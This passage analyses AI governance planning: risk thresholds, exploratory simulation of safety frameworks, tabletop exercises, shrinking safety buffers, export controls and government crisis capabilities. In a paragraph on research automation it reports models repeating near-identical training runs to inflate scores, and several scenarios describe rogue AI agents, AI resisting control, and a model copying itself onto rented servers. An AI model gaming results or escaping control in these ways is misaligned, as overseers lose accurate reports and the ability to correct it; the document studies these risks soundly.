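At present, AI companies mostly set their own limits on acceptable risk, often without stating a number. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company without a stated limit still sets one through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders cannot examine it. They also found that several companies measure their risk against their competitors', which could let standards fall across the industry. Clymer and colleagues' example leaves the limit blank for the developer to fill in.

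Choices that look technical can determine how much risk is acceptable. Gupta and colleagues counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant and covered at least 10 percent of the measurement scale. One scale was the estimated chance that a plan would cause mass casualties, so a model that raised that chance from 1 percent to 10 percent would not have met the standard. Many of those at risk from an attack meant to kill or injure at least 100 people would probably choose a stricter standard.

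A company is also poorly placed to set a limit for society. If five companies each tolerate 0.1 incidents a year, the public faces one every two years. The companies earn money from releasing their models, while most of the possible victims have no say in the decision. The Netherlands deals with a similar problem at the Afsluitdijk, where the government itself sets the flood protection standard and leaves the engineers to work out how to meet it.

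A government that tried to do the same for AI would struggle to enforce a limit on expected incidents, because nobody knows how many people will attempt an attack. Stelling and colleagues recommend the more practical approach of pairing each capability threshold with a safeguard threshold. For example, once a model gives novices a specified amount of help, its safeguards might have to withstand skilled attackers for a specified number of hours. A company that could not meet the standard would have to pause development or deployment. Inspectors could check both numbers without estimating how many attackers there are. Officials would still need to estimate that, and decide how much harm to tolerate, when they chose the numbers.

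## Can AI safety frameworks be tested against many simulated futures?

A company could test its thresholds, buffers and safeguards in simulation before relying on them, much as RAND tested the Inland Empire's water plan. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published such a test of a frontier safety framework, although at least two have been proposed. Several groups test AI policies against a few written futures or in role-playing exercises. A small version of the simulation test needs only arithmetic and is useful even without a reliable model of AI progress.

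### Proposals without a model

A 2023 proposal on an online forum described how analysts could apply RDM to AI governance. They would build an agent-based model, a simulation in which many actors, including governments, AI companies, civil society groups and users, follow their own rules and react to one another. An algorithm would search for good combinations of measures, and analysts would retest the best ones in tens of thousands of futures. The proposal sketched applications to fairness and existential risk but did not include a working model.

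A 2026 proposal suggested building an open-source model with EMA Workbench that policy organizations could adapt to their own plans. Its author knew of nobody using exploratory modeling for AI governance. The possibilities multiply quickly in the proposal's main example, a Chinese move against Taiwan. The proposal lists three forms the move could take and four possible outcomes for the island's chip factories, which makes 12 combinations before an analyst considers whether the United States had stockpiled chips and whether the Dutch government would restrict exports of chipmaking machines.

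The 2026 proposal also lists some risks. Organizations that used the same model would share its blind spots and might fail together. AI companies could run it to predict what their critics would do. Policy organizations may be too busy to use it.

Others have recommended the approach in more general terms. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that governments use RDM to choose which emergency capabilities to fund, and *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) calls simulation one of the most underused tools in AI governance.

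The closest thing to an application is *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, June 2026), which looked for policies to reduce three harms from AI in the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. Members of the public suggested 31 possible actions against political manipulation, such as news publishers disclosing their use of AI. A policy package can include or omit each action, so there are just over 2 billion possible packages. The study searched these with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates found so far.

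To score a package, a language model rewrote three short stories about the harm as if the policies were in force. A model matched to the public's ratings then estimated how much less severe and widespread the harm had become. The score also included cost and public support. The algorithm chose only a few cheap and popular actions when Barnett and colleagues weighted all three equally, but many more when they gave priority to reducing harm.

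This method tests a huge number of policies against only three futures, and a package that works in all three could fail in a fourth. The scores also measure how much safer a story seems, and a language model asked to describe a world with a certain policy may simply assume that the policy works. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that they measure perceived harm, and they offer the method as a way to choose which policies to study more closely.

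*Policy Robustness & Uncertainty in Model-based Decision Support for the Energy Transition* (2025) tests policy packages for India's power sector under thousands of simulated futures with different technical, economic and political conditions. Running the full model that many times was impractical, so the researchers trained emulators, which are fast approximations of it. AI planners could use the same technique, but they have no accepted model to approximate.

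### Testing a policy by writing a story

In October 2025 the AI Futures Project, which wrote the forecast AI 2027, published *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*. It proposes a test that needs no software. Anyone recommending a policy should try to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better. At each step the writer asks what happens next and whether the people in the story are acting in their own interests.

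Some policies turn out to be little more than slogans. A writer whose plan is to beat China to AGI has to explain what the United States would do with its lead before China caught up. Other policies rest on a bad analogy. Retraining helped workers through earlier waves of automation, but in a scenario where AI can do all office work, AI may soon be able to do the jobs people retrain for too.

The AI Futures Project found a gap in its own plan this way while writing a story in which the United States and China agreed to pause development before either had an AI that surpassed the best human programmers. The writers realized that the two countries would have trouble checking each other's compliance because much of the necessary technology did not exist. They added a crash program earlier in the story to develop it, which changed the policies they wanted governments to pursue now.

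A similar exercise might have helped OpenAI. Anyone writing a detailed account in advance of the day a model first looked Critical would have had to say which research would stop and which computers were secure enough for the research that continued. When a model did first look Critical, in August 2026, OpenAI was still working out some of those requirements.

Having a plausible story in which a policy succeeds is only a minimum standard, because the policy may fail in many other stories. The AI Futures Project also warns that people tend to overestimate how likely an event is once they have imagined it in detail, and that a writer may become more confident while still confused about parts of the story. For this reason, it plans to write several scenarios with different starting points.

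### Five futures from the British government

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives officials a common set of futures for testing their policies.

| Scenario | AI compared with humans | What else happens by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Better at a minority of cognitive tasks | Little economic gain, and most harms contained |
| Open Frontier | Better at a minority of cognitive tasks | Open-weight models nearly catch up, and misuse is widespread |
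| Augmented Growth | Equal to most people at most cognitive tasks | An economic boom, with shared safety standards among allies |
| Transformation Economy | Equal to most people at most cognitive tasks | Widespread job losses, with profits going mostly overseas |
| Take-Off | Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | An arms race, and AI systems that resist human control |

The office developed its method for an earlier set of scenarios in 2023. It chose five major uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes, which produced 32 combinations. It removed the implausible or incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative. The 2026 edition has six uncertainties, each scored from 1 to 5, which allows 15,625 combinations. The office describes five of them.

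Like an RDM analyst, the office does not say how likely each future is. It also leaves out British government action, so that officials can add their own policies and see what changes. But a policy could work in all five futures and still fail in one the office did not write. The office admits, for example, that its scenarios generally assume more capable AI will be more widely used. A future with very capable AI and little adoption gets less attention, even though it could be just as dangerous.

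The ranges can also go out of date. At the lowest capability score, AI in 2030 supports scientific discoveries but can't drive breakthroughs on its own. Three months after the office published the scenarios, OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution, so that score already looks too low for mathematics. Analysts with a computer model could raise the lower limit and rerun the model the same day, but the office would have to rewrite its narratives.

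### RAND's crisis exercises

RAND tests people's responses as well as their plans. In its Day After AGI exercises, 10 to 16 participants usually play senior officials advising the president of the United States during a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. The exercise takes two hours and requires no preparation. Halfway through, an expert briefs the participants on a new development that usually makes the crisis worse. Notetakers record what the participants disagreed about and what they wished the government had prepared.

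Rich Girven, who works on RAND's AGI games, reported in autumn 2025 that RAND had run them 52 times, using nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of participants' time. RAND now says on its *"Day After" AGI Games* page that it has run hundreds of simulations. An older game, Intelligence Rising, lets players explore how AI might develop over a longer period. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on 43 games over four years and concluded that races between developers were destabilizing and international cooperation was crucial.

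In one of RAND's scenarios, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried it out. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report that in all four runs the response depended on whom the players blamed. If China was responsible, they wanted to prepare for a wider conflict, but if a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help to stop the AI from spreading. They also looked for measures that would make sense in either case, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that might be compromised.

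In a companion report on six runs of an exercise about responding to a Chinese AGI program, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) found that players' recommendations depended on how much time they thought they had. Those who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a decisive advantage favored more aggressive action and were willing to bypass the government's normal procedures. In ten exercises about an AI-designed virus, with 119 participants, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) found that the most important need was better biological surveillance and early warning.

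The most direct evidence about triggers comes from three exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) found that without agreed thresholds for a national crisis, the officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. In the scenario, criminals were misusing a model from a company that the government had funded, so officials had some influence over the developer. That influence stopped helping once an equally capable open-weight model appeared.

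These exercises show how people might behave, which is hard to model on a computer. But repeating a scenario with new players mainly tests how much the response depends on the players, not what would have happened if the attack had spread half as fast. RAND's first 52 runs each took about 27 hours of participants' time, so 1,000 runs would take about 27,000 hours, much of it from people who are hard to schedule. In 2025, Smith and colleagues still listed the analysis of trends across many runs as future work.

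### What more runs would add

A single plausible story is enough to show that a plan can fail. It can also reveal a missing step or an actor the planners forgot. For example, an analyst who had modeled only a company's own safeguards could learn from the European exercises to include rival open-weight models.

Simulating many futures can show the conditions under which a plan starts to fail. A planner may know that a safeguard arrives too late when AI progresses very quickly, but not how fast progress must be for that to happen, or whether the answer changes if engineers can build the safeguard in six months. Testing two plans in the same futures also makes the comparison fair, whereas someone who writes a separate story for each plan can easily favor one without meaning to. A computer will also include dull combinations of conditions that no storyteller would choose.

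The two approaches work well together. Planners can use stories and exercises to decide which factors matter, and then vary those factors systematically.

### A test with 48 futures

Suppose a developer's framework leaves a safety buffer of two doublings. It triggers work on a new safeguard when a model reaches a quarter of the capability level that would be dangerous. As with the sea wall, the time between readings counts as part of the delay, so the framework fails if

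test interval + build time > 2 × doubling time

Nobody knows how fast the capability will grow or how long the safeguard will take to build. The analyst tries doubling times of 2, 4, 6 and 8 months, build times of 3, 6, 9 and 12 months, and test intervals of 1, 3 and 6 months. These combine into 48 futures, and the framework fails in 25 of them. The table shows how many of the three test intervals lead to failure for each pair of doubling time and build time.

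| Doubling time | 3-month build | 6-month build | 9-month build | 12-month build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 months | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 months | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 8 months | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With so few runs, the analyst can do scenario discovery by eye. The framework fails in 17 of the 18 futures with a doubling time of at most 4 months and a build time of at least 6 months. This condition therefore has a density of 94 percent, and its coverage is 68 percent because it includes 17 of the 25 failures. The one exception has a doubling time of 4 months, a build time of 6 months and monthly tests, and the safeguard is ready a month before it is needed.

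The eight failures outside the box would be easier to miss. In three of them, engineers can build the safeguard in three months, but the developer tests too rarely for the pace of progress. In the other five, capability doubles every six or eight months, but the safeguard takes nine months or a year to build. Someone choosing scenarios by hand might well assume slow progress is safe and never test it with a slow engineering project.

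The analyst can now try some improvements. The developer controls the test interval, so one option is to test every month in every future.

| Change to the framework | Failures in 48 futures |
|---|---|
| None | 25 |
| Monthly tests | 18 |
| A third doubling of buffer | 14 |
| Build times cut in half | 14 |
| Third doubling and halved build times | 7 |
| All three changes | 3 |

Doubling the buffer a third time and halving build times each leave 14 failures, 12 of them in the same futures. The other two differ because faster engineering doesn't shorten the wait for the next test. With monthly tests, halving the build time prevents some failures that the larger buffer doesn't, but the larger buffer can do better when the test interval is as long as the build time.

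Either change alone eliminates every failure in which capability doubles every six or eight months. If the developer makes both, the only failures left are those in which capability doubles every two months. If the developer also tests monthly, the only failure left is the case in which the safeguard would originally have taken a year. To prevent that failure, the developer would need a fourth doubling of buffer, a safeguard built in advance, or a way to slow down.

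### How far to trust the results

The framework fails in 25 of the 48 futures (52 percent). As with the Inland Empire's plan, this rate is not a probability. It depends heavily on which futures the analyst includes, so two honest analysts could report very different rates. Without the two-month doubling time, the framework fails in 14 of 36 futures (39 percent). With the two-month doubling time but without the eight-month one, it fails in 24 of 36 (67 percent).

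Small changes to the formula also change the number of failures. In three of the futures, the safeguard is ready exactly when the model becomes dangerous, which counts as a success. If every project ran a week late, there would be 28 failures. If the analyst assumed that the developer waited half a test interval on average, rather than a whole one, there would be 21. The density of 94 percent rests on 18 runs, so one different result would change it by more than five points.

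A bigger problem is that nobody has validated a model of AI progress. The test assumes steady doubling, although a new AI model could use up the whole buffer in one jump, and it assumes that the developer's plan has no effect on the speed of progress. More elaborate models have not been reliable either. Even Lifland and colleagues' model gave the latest acceleration a very low probability. Running a doubtful model thousands of times shows in more detail what follows from its assumptions, but doesn't make them more accurate.

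The simulated futures also contain only dangers that somebody thought to include. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that many of the harms AI could cause have not been imagined yet, so analysts can't list the events they would assign probabilities to. They propose that some teams write detailed catastrophe stories while insurance underwriters independently estimate how likely and costly each would be. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism, where the government has asked them to estimate their losses from a fictional car bomb that spreads radioactive cesium over Atlanta. Nobody has yet tried the full process for AI. It might help because the 48 futures can show that a safeguard will be late but not that it is the wrong one.

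Advocates of exploratory modeling reply that they are looking for a framework's weak points, not estimating its odds of failure. The title of a paper on energy makes the same case: *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (2026). Adding or removing futures changes the failure rate but not the result in each remaining future. A framework with a two-doubling buffer fails when the doubling time is four months and the build takes nine, however likely that combination is. A critic can dispute the formula, but that is a narrower argument than one about when AGI will arrive.

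This reply justifies using the test to find what could go wrong, and it supports the advice of Sarma and colleagues to plan for inconvenient futures as well as comfortable ones. But improvements cost money, and a developer can't protect against every future in which it might fail, so it has to judge which failures are likely enough to matter. The simulation can make that judgment easier. Suppose a failure would cost 20 times as much as adding a third doubling of buffer. The larger buffer prevents 11 of the 25 failures, so it is worth the cost if the developer thinks there is more than a 5 percent chance that the real future will resemble one of those 11. People who disagree about the exact probability may still agree that it is above 5 percent.

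The developer can also use the results to decide what to monitor. Its framework is likely to fail if doubling times fall to about four months while safeguards still take six months or more to build. METR's latest doubling time for software tasks is 3.6 months, and Anthropic's ASL-3 protections took at least seven months. If a dangerous capability grew at that rate and a developer tested for it every six months, a similar safeguard would need a buffer of about 3.6 doublings, so work would have to start when the capability reached a twelfth of the dangerous level. With monthly tests, the buffer would need to be about 2.2 doublings, which is still more than the framework allows.

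## What if the plan itself speeds up or delays the capability?

The North Sea will rise at the same rate whether Dutch planners publish a forecast, build a dike or cancel one. AI planners, however, may change when a capability arrives. Their forecasts may attract investors, their pauses may let a rival take the lead, and their own models may speed up the research that produces the next ones. Arrival is endogenous when its timing depends on the planners' own actions, forecasts and announcements. This is a problem for both RDM and DAPP, which usually treat the thing planners are uncertain about as external.

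### Where it enters the calculations

RDM can misrank plans when a plan affects the arrival date, because analysts treat that date as outside the planners' control and test every plan against the same dates. In the earlier example, monitoring and responding (Plan C) cost 73 if the capability arrived in year 3, while running the safeguard from the start (Plan A) cost 80. Suppose a rival learns of Plan C, concludes that nobody will demand safeguards until the capability exists, and speeds up so that it arrives in year 2. Plan C then costs 83. An analyst who compared the two plans in the year 3 row would wrongly rank Plan C ahead, because the capability arrives in year 3 only under Plan A.

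Analysts can repair this by describing each future s only by things the planner cannot influence, such as how far behind the rival is and how it tends to react. They then calculate the arrival date from the plan a and the future together:

arrival date = t(a, s)

Analysts can calculate regret as before, but they now need a model of how rivals, investors and governments respond to the plan, which is much harder to write down than a range of dates.

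In DAPP, planners set a trigger ahead of a tipping point to leave time to act. For a sea wall, they subtract the sea-level rise expected during the lead time from the tipping point, and starting construction doesn't change how fast the sea rises. But an AI developer that reaches its trigger might announce it, pause, or use its new model for research, and any of these could change how long the safety buffer lasts.

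### Forecasts that move the date

Moore's Law began as an observation about how quickly the number of components on a chip was growing. The semiconductor industry then used it as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, and companies invested because they expected to fall behind otherwise. Gordon Moore later called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Sarma and colleagues think AGI forecasts can work similarly. A forecast of early arrival draws money and talent into the field, which may bring arrival closer, while a forecast of late arrival may reduce investment or make people complacent.

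A forecast can also prevent what it predicts. If a warning of dangerous AI by 2028 led governments to slow development, the AI might not arrive by then, and the forecaster would look foolish. This makes track records harder to interpret, because a forecast that turned out wrong may have been useful.

Nobody seems to have measured how much any forecast has changed the pace of AI development. Investors and forecasters watch the same benchmarks, so shorter timelines and larger investments would probably appear together even if neither caused the other. Beliefs about what the winner gains may affect the pace more than beliefs about dates, because someone who expects AGI in 2030 but sees no great advantage in being first has little reason to hurry. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, attribute an all-out race to the expectation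 that the first country to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

Even monitoring can affect when a capability arrives. Mowshowitz writes that METR's November assessment of research at Anthropic persuaded many people to expect faster progress. METR quotes Anthropic as saying it made redactions because the information "could accelerate other AI developers". If Anthropic was right, a fuller report would have been a better signpost but might also have brought forward the capability it was meant to warn about.

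### Thresholds as targets

When a company or regulator publishes a threshold, developers may respond in ways that make the signpost less reliable. They can train a model for the test, which raises its score without making it more capable and causes a false alarm. They can train it for the underlying skill, which makes the capability arrive sooner. They can also avoid measuring the skill.

Few companies would deliberately teach a model to make weapons, but automated research is both a danger threshold and a commercial goal. Leading AI companies say openly that they are building automated researchers. The threshold that a company's safety staff treat as a warning is therefore also a target for its research staff.

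Sarma and colleagues expect companies to be reluctant to measure research automation on their own. A company that published a high figure could alarm regulators and damage its reputation, while a competitor that had not measured its automation would have nothing to disclose. They suggest that companies agree to measure it together, through voluntary commitments or a government-run arrangement.

Keeping a test secret helps only if outsiders can trust whoever holds the questions. OpenAI paid for the development of the FrontierMath test and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems were not told, and OpenAI disclosed the arrangement only on the day it announced its o3 model's results. This case shows why a planner should ask who has seen a test before using it as a trigger, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI trained on the problems.

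### Pausing with a rival close behind

Suppose a leading developer is 4 months ahead of its only serious rival and pauses for 6 months. If the rival keeps its pace, it reaches the capability 4 months after the leader would have done, and the leader gets there 2 months later. The world has gained 4 months rather than 6, and the capability arrives first at the rival. In general, as long as the rival keeps its pace,

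delay to first arrival = the shorter of the pause and the lead

A pause of a year would also gain only 4 months. The result depends on how the rival responds.

| Rival's response to a 6-month pause | Delay to first arrival | Who arrives first |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its pace | 4 months | Rival, by 2 months |
| Works faster and saves a month | 3 months | Rival, by 3 months |
| Pauses for 6 months too | 6 months | Leader, by 4 months |

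Whether a 4-month delay is worth giving up the lead depends on how people use the time and how careful the rival is. A government might use it to finish a defense that works against anyone's model. If it does nothing, and the rival has weaker safeguards, the pause may leave everyone worse off.

In practice, a company's lead depends on which rival it is measured against. A six-month pause by all the leading companies would use up most or all of their lead over open-weight models in hacking. But Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were tied at the top of Epoch AI's general capability index. Judging by their public models, neither company could have delayed first arrival by much by pausing alone.

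The formula also assumes that the rival's progress does not depend on the leader. But many developers use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. If a leader stops releasing new models, these rivals lose a source of better answers to learn from, so the pause could slow them too. A leader that pauses research but keeps releasing its models does not slow rivals in this way.

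### The American rule on remote chip access

Governments can try to lengthen a lead by slowing the country that is behind. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Since November 2023, it has also required licenses for exports to Chinese-owned companies in other countries, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Chinese developers could still rent computing power from foreign data centers that had bought the chips legally.

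A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, restricts this too. BIS (2026), the export control bureau of the US Commerce Department, says the aim is to stop companies from using remote access to get around existing limits. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a license if they know the chips will go to a data center that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centers already above it have 90 days to get a license. The rule also tightens limits on chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

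The government made the rule public only a few days before it took effect and is accepting comments afterward. A long consultation could have improved the drafting, but it would have given companies time to buy chips before the restrictions began. The rule's computing threshold is already influencing behavior. Because the rule counts the combined computing power of linked data centers, Morrison Foerster advises operators to check whether their sites count as linked and to consider whether to separate the computing they provide to Chinese customers.

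Early reports suggest that the rule could delay Chinese models. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed people who say that Moonshot's major releases, now about six months apart, could be a year or more apart if the company lost all its overseas computing power. Another Chinese company, Z.AI, had planned to release its next flagship model in November. American companies' safeguards against distillation had already delayed the model, and the new rule could push it into 2027.

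Chinese developers are also adapting. In November Z.AI released a smaller model with a new design, which it says performs as well as models three or four times its size. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents found increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' answers to offset the shortage of chips (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). Experts say the restrictions limit access in the short term but give China another reason to speed up work on its own chips (AFP, *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs*, 2026).

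If American companies are ahead, slowing Chinese ones gives the leaders more room to slow down but does not by itself change the date of first arrival. In the pause example, controls that lengthened the lead from 4 months to 7 would let the leader pause for 6 months, delaying first arrival by the full 6, and still finish a month ahead. But this works only if the leader uses the extra time for safety, and the controls do not affect one American company's lead over another.

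Export controls on advanced chips may help if a dangerous capability is a year away and do harm if it is ten years away, because by then China may have its own chips and the United States may have lost its influence over China's supply. The value of the policy therefore depends on the arrival date, which the planners don't know.

### A buffer that shrinks

AI that speeds up AI research can shorten a safety buffer after the trigger has gone off. Suppose a developer leaves a buffer of three doublings, each doubling takes 4 months, and the safeguard takes 10 months to build. At a steady pace the buffer lasts 12 months, so the safeguard is ready with 2 months to spare. If each doubling takes a fraction r as long as the one before, the buffer lasts

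4 × (1 + r + r²) months

| Change in doubling time | Length of the three doublings | Buffer lasts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 4 and 4 months | 12 months |
| Each takes 10% less time | 4, 3.6 and 3.2 months | 10.8 months |
| Each takes 30% less time | 4, 2.8 and 2.0 months | 8.8 months |

With the 30 percent reduction, the safeguard is more than a month late. It is late whenever each doubling takes over 18 percent less time than the one before. A sudden speedup could be worse. If research became twice as fast after the first doubling, the other two would take 2 months each, and the buffer would last 8 months in total.

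The developer could set its trigger one doubling earlier, at a sixteenth of the dangerous level instead of an eighth. That would add at least 4 months, enough in every case above, but the developer would have to pay for the safeguard sooner and act on weaker evidence. Extra buffer also doesn't help a developer that has waited too long. If a doubling takes 4 months today and each later one takes 30 percent less time than the one before, the capability will pass every level, however high, within 13.3 months. Shortages of chips or energy would presumably slow the growth before then, but a safeguard that takes longer than 13 months to build should already be under way.

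AI might speed up work on the safeguard too. In the 30 percent case, cutting the 10-month build by an eighth would be just enough. Whether AI can save that much time depends on the work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other human researchers and 50 percent for guessing. AI may therefore help more with safeguards that engineers already know how to build than with unsolved problems in safety research.

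### How much research can AI do?

Two studies from October 2026 give very different impressions of how fast the buffer might shrink. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments and interpret the results. In eight AI research tasks, a model or a human expert described experiments to a separate coding agent, which ran them on a single H100 chip for up to 40 hours. At least two of the 24 recruited experts tried each task, and Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best human attempt.

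They calculated

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needs to reach a score ÷ computing time the model needs to reach it

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37, and cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt as the experts. The best models' multiplier had doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months since. When Jaffe and Sherburn substituted this trend into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this naive because it assumes that their tasks represent research at the leading companies and that the trend will continue.

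Their other measure gives less reason to expect a sudden acceleration. The quality of the models' final results, compared with the experts', has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023. Models have quickly become more efficient at reaching an expert's score, but they are not going beyond it any faster than before. The tasks also gave quick feedback and were easy to score, unlike much research.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a harder test, in which two models had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time and no internet access, and neither had seen the human method. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, or 15 percent after an adjustment for slower training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

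Both models also made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score. Fable 5 wrote that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If people have to check everything an AI reports about its research, they lose some of the time it saves. Newer models that already knew the human method still fell short of it. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, although they call recent progress exceptionally fast.

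Other results from November point both ways:

- METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This compares two models, so it doesn't show how much either helps compared with working alone.
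- Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals from papers available in 2025 and compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models anticipated the broad directions but were much worse at anticipating specific methods. A good idea that no human pursued would have counted against them.

These findings are compatible if AI speeds up work on a well-defined problem much more than it helps people find new problems and methods. A likely reason, given by Newsroom America, is that reinforcement learning is hard to apply when success is slow to confirm, as it is for a new research direction. The overall pace would then depend on how much of the remaining work needs human judgment. Sarma and colleagues add that if new discoveries are getting harder to make, developers may need more automation just to maintain the current pace.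 However, METR's assessment, as summarized by Mowshowitz, found no bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration.

Past trends do not show which row of the buffer table is realistic. METR's latest doubling time for software tasks is 16 percent shorter than its average since 2023. That drop was spread over several doublings, although METR had also changed its tasks, which may explain part of it. The faster growth of Anthropic's capability index since October 2025 looks more like a sudden change. A developer should test its buffer against both gradual and sudden speedups.

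### Planning for other people's responses

Analysts can add rivals to the simulation. Combining the 48 futures in the earlier test with four possible leads and three possible responses would produce 576 futures, which a laptop could run in seconds. The bigger problem is credibility, because every rule for how a rival behaves is a guess that critics can dispute. Sarma and colleagues recommend a related approach, which is to ask forecasters how their dates would change under different strategies. Governments will follow only one of those strategies, so nobody will be able to check most of the forecasts against what happens.

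Game theory assumes that the rival is planning too. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Both economies would grow fastest if the two countries cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does. The possibility of new superweapons or a preemptive strike makes the rivalry worse. Shared dangers, such as AI that neither side can control, could make cooperation possible.

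The table uses invented payoffs to show how this can happen. Higher numbers are better for the government making the choice. The last two rows assume that each country that races adds a risk of disaster, which lowers both countries' payoffs by 2.

| Government's choice | Rival restrains itself | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | 3 | 0 |
| Racing | 4 | 1 |
| Restraint, with shared risk | 3 | −2 |
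| Racing, with shared risk | 2 | −3 |

Without the shared risk, racing is better whatever the rival does. Restraint becomes better, again whatever the rival does, when the harm from each racer's contribution to the risk exceeds 1, so a government that put this harm at 0.5 would still race. The answer depends on payoffs nobody can measure, and people cooperate less in experiments when they are unsure where the danger begins.

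Planners can also try to change the situation with what Dewar called shaping actions. Export controls and safeguards against distillation are meant to slow a rival, but they reduce sales and give the rival a stronger incentive to become self-sufficient. A developer could slow itself by not using its newest model for research until the next safeguard is ready, but it might lose its lead. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to reduce the advantage of being first by making its AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, so that coming second would not be a disaster. Their proposals are useful whenever AGI arrives, but they cost money and, by design, do nothing to delay it.

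A developer can also make its restraint conditional on its rivals, as Anthropic now does. In the pause example, an agreement to stop together would gain 6 months instead of 4 and keep the leader in front. But the leader has to be able to tell whether the rival has stopped, which requires inspections or other access to the rival's computers, and the rival will want the same in return. If the leader takes 2 months to discover that the rival is still working, its lead falls from 4 months to 2. If the companies are level, any undetected cheating puts the cheater ahead.

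## What must governments be able to do when a trigger fires?

Usually only a government can inspect a rival's computers or order a careless company to stop. A trigger in a company's safety framework normally commits only that company to act, for example by delaying a release or tightening security. Suppose a model copied itself onto rented servers. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a government would need to know who would detect this, which agency would take charge, whom to consult, and whether anyone had the legal power to make the cloud provider shut the servers down. Officials who had to settle these questions during the crisis could respond too late, even with an excellent signpost. Laws that make companies report incidents have a similar weakness, because the agency that receives a report may be unable to contain the incident.

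### Rating what a government would need

In a pilot published in August 2026, Mengesha and colleagues applied capabilities-based planning, the method military planners use, to AI crises. The pilot covers four classes of threat: loss of control over an AI system, the use of AI to concentrate power, biological threats and cyber threats.

Within each class, the scenarios differ on three yes-or-no features. For cyber threats, these are whether someone intends the harm, whether only a few actors have the capability, and whether the AI acts without human approval. Eight combinations in each of four classes would allow 32 scenarios, but the library contains 28 or 29 (the paper gives both figures). If several scenarios fitted one combination, the team chose the most severe. The team chose the features in advance, hoping to avoid a lopsided set like the one American homeland security planners used.

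The team defines a capability as a function applied to a target, such as containing a deployed model, and lists 65 of them. A rater judges each capability in each scenario on five criteria.

| Criterion | Question | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable | Does the scenario create a need for it? | Yes or no |
| Deployable | Could a competent government improvise it in time? | Yes or no |
| Necessary | Would the response fail without it? | Yes or no |
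| Effectiveness | How much would it change the outcome? | Three points |
| Externalities | How much harm would using it cause? | Three points |

A government can then apply whichever decision rule it prefers. Under a "no-regret" rule, for example, it would count the scenarios in which a capability is applicable, at least partly effective and not severely harmful. A more cautious government might consider only capabilities that have no substitute in the worst scenarios.

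Mengesha and colleagues have so far rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. With 28 scenarios, the full matrix has 1,820 cells, so the pilot covers a fifth of it. The team attributes this to a shortage of working hours and presents the results as illustrations.

Two forms of coordination, mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked at or near the top under almost every rule, so a government could start on both before deciding how much risk to accept. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to stop the crisis. Mobilizing institutions met that standard in 4 percent of scenarios, compared with 32 percent for containing deployed models. Coordination therefore seems to help in most crises without ending many of them. The agreement among the rules is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they all use ratings from the same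 small team.

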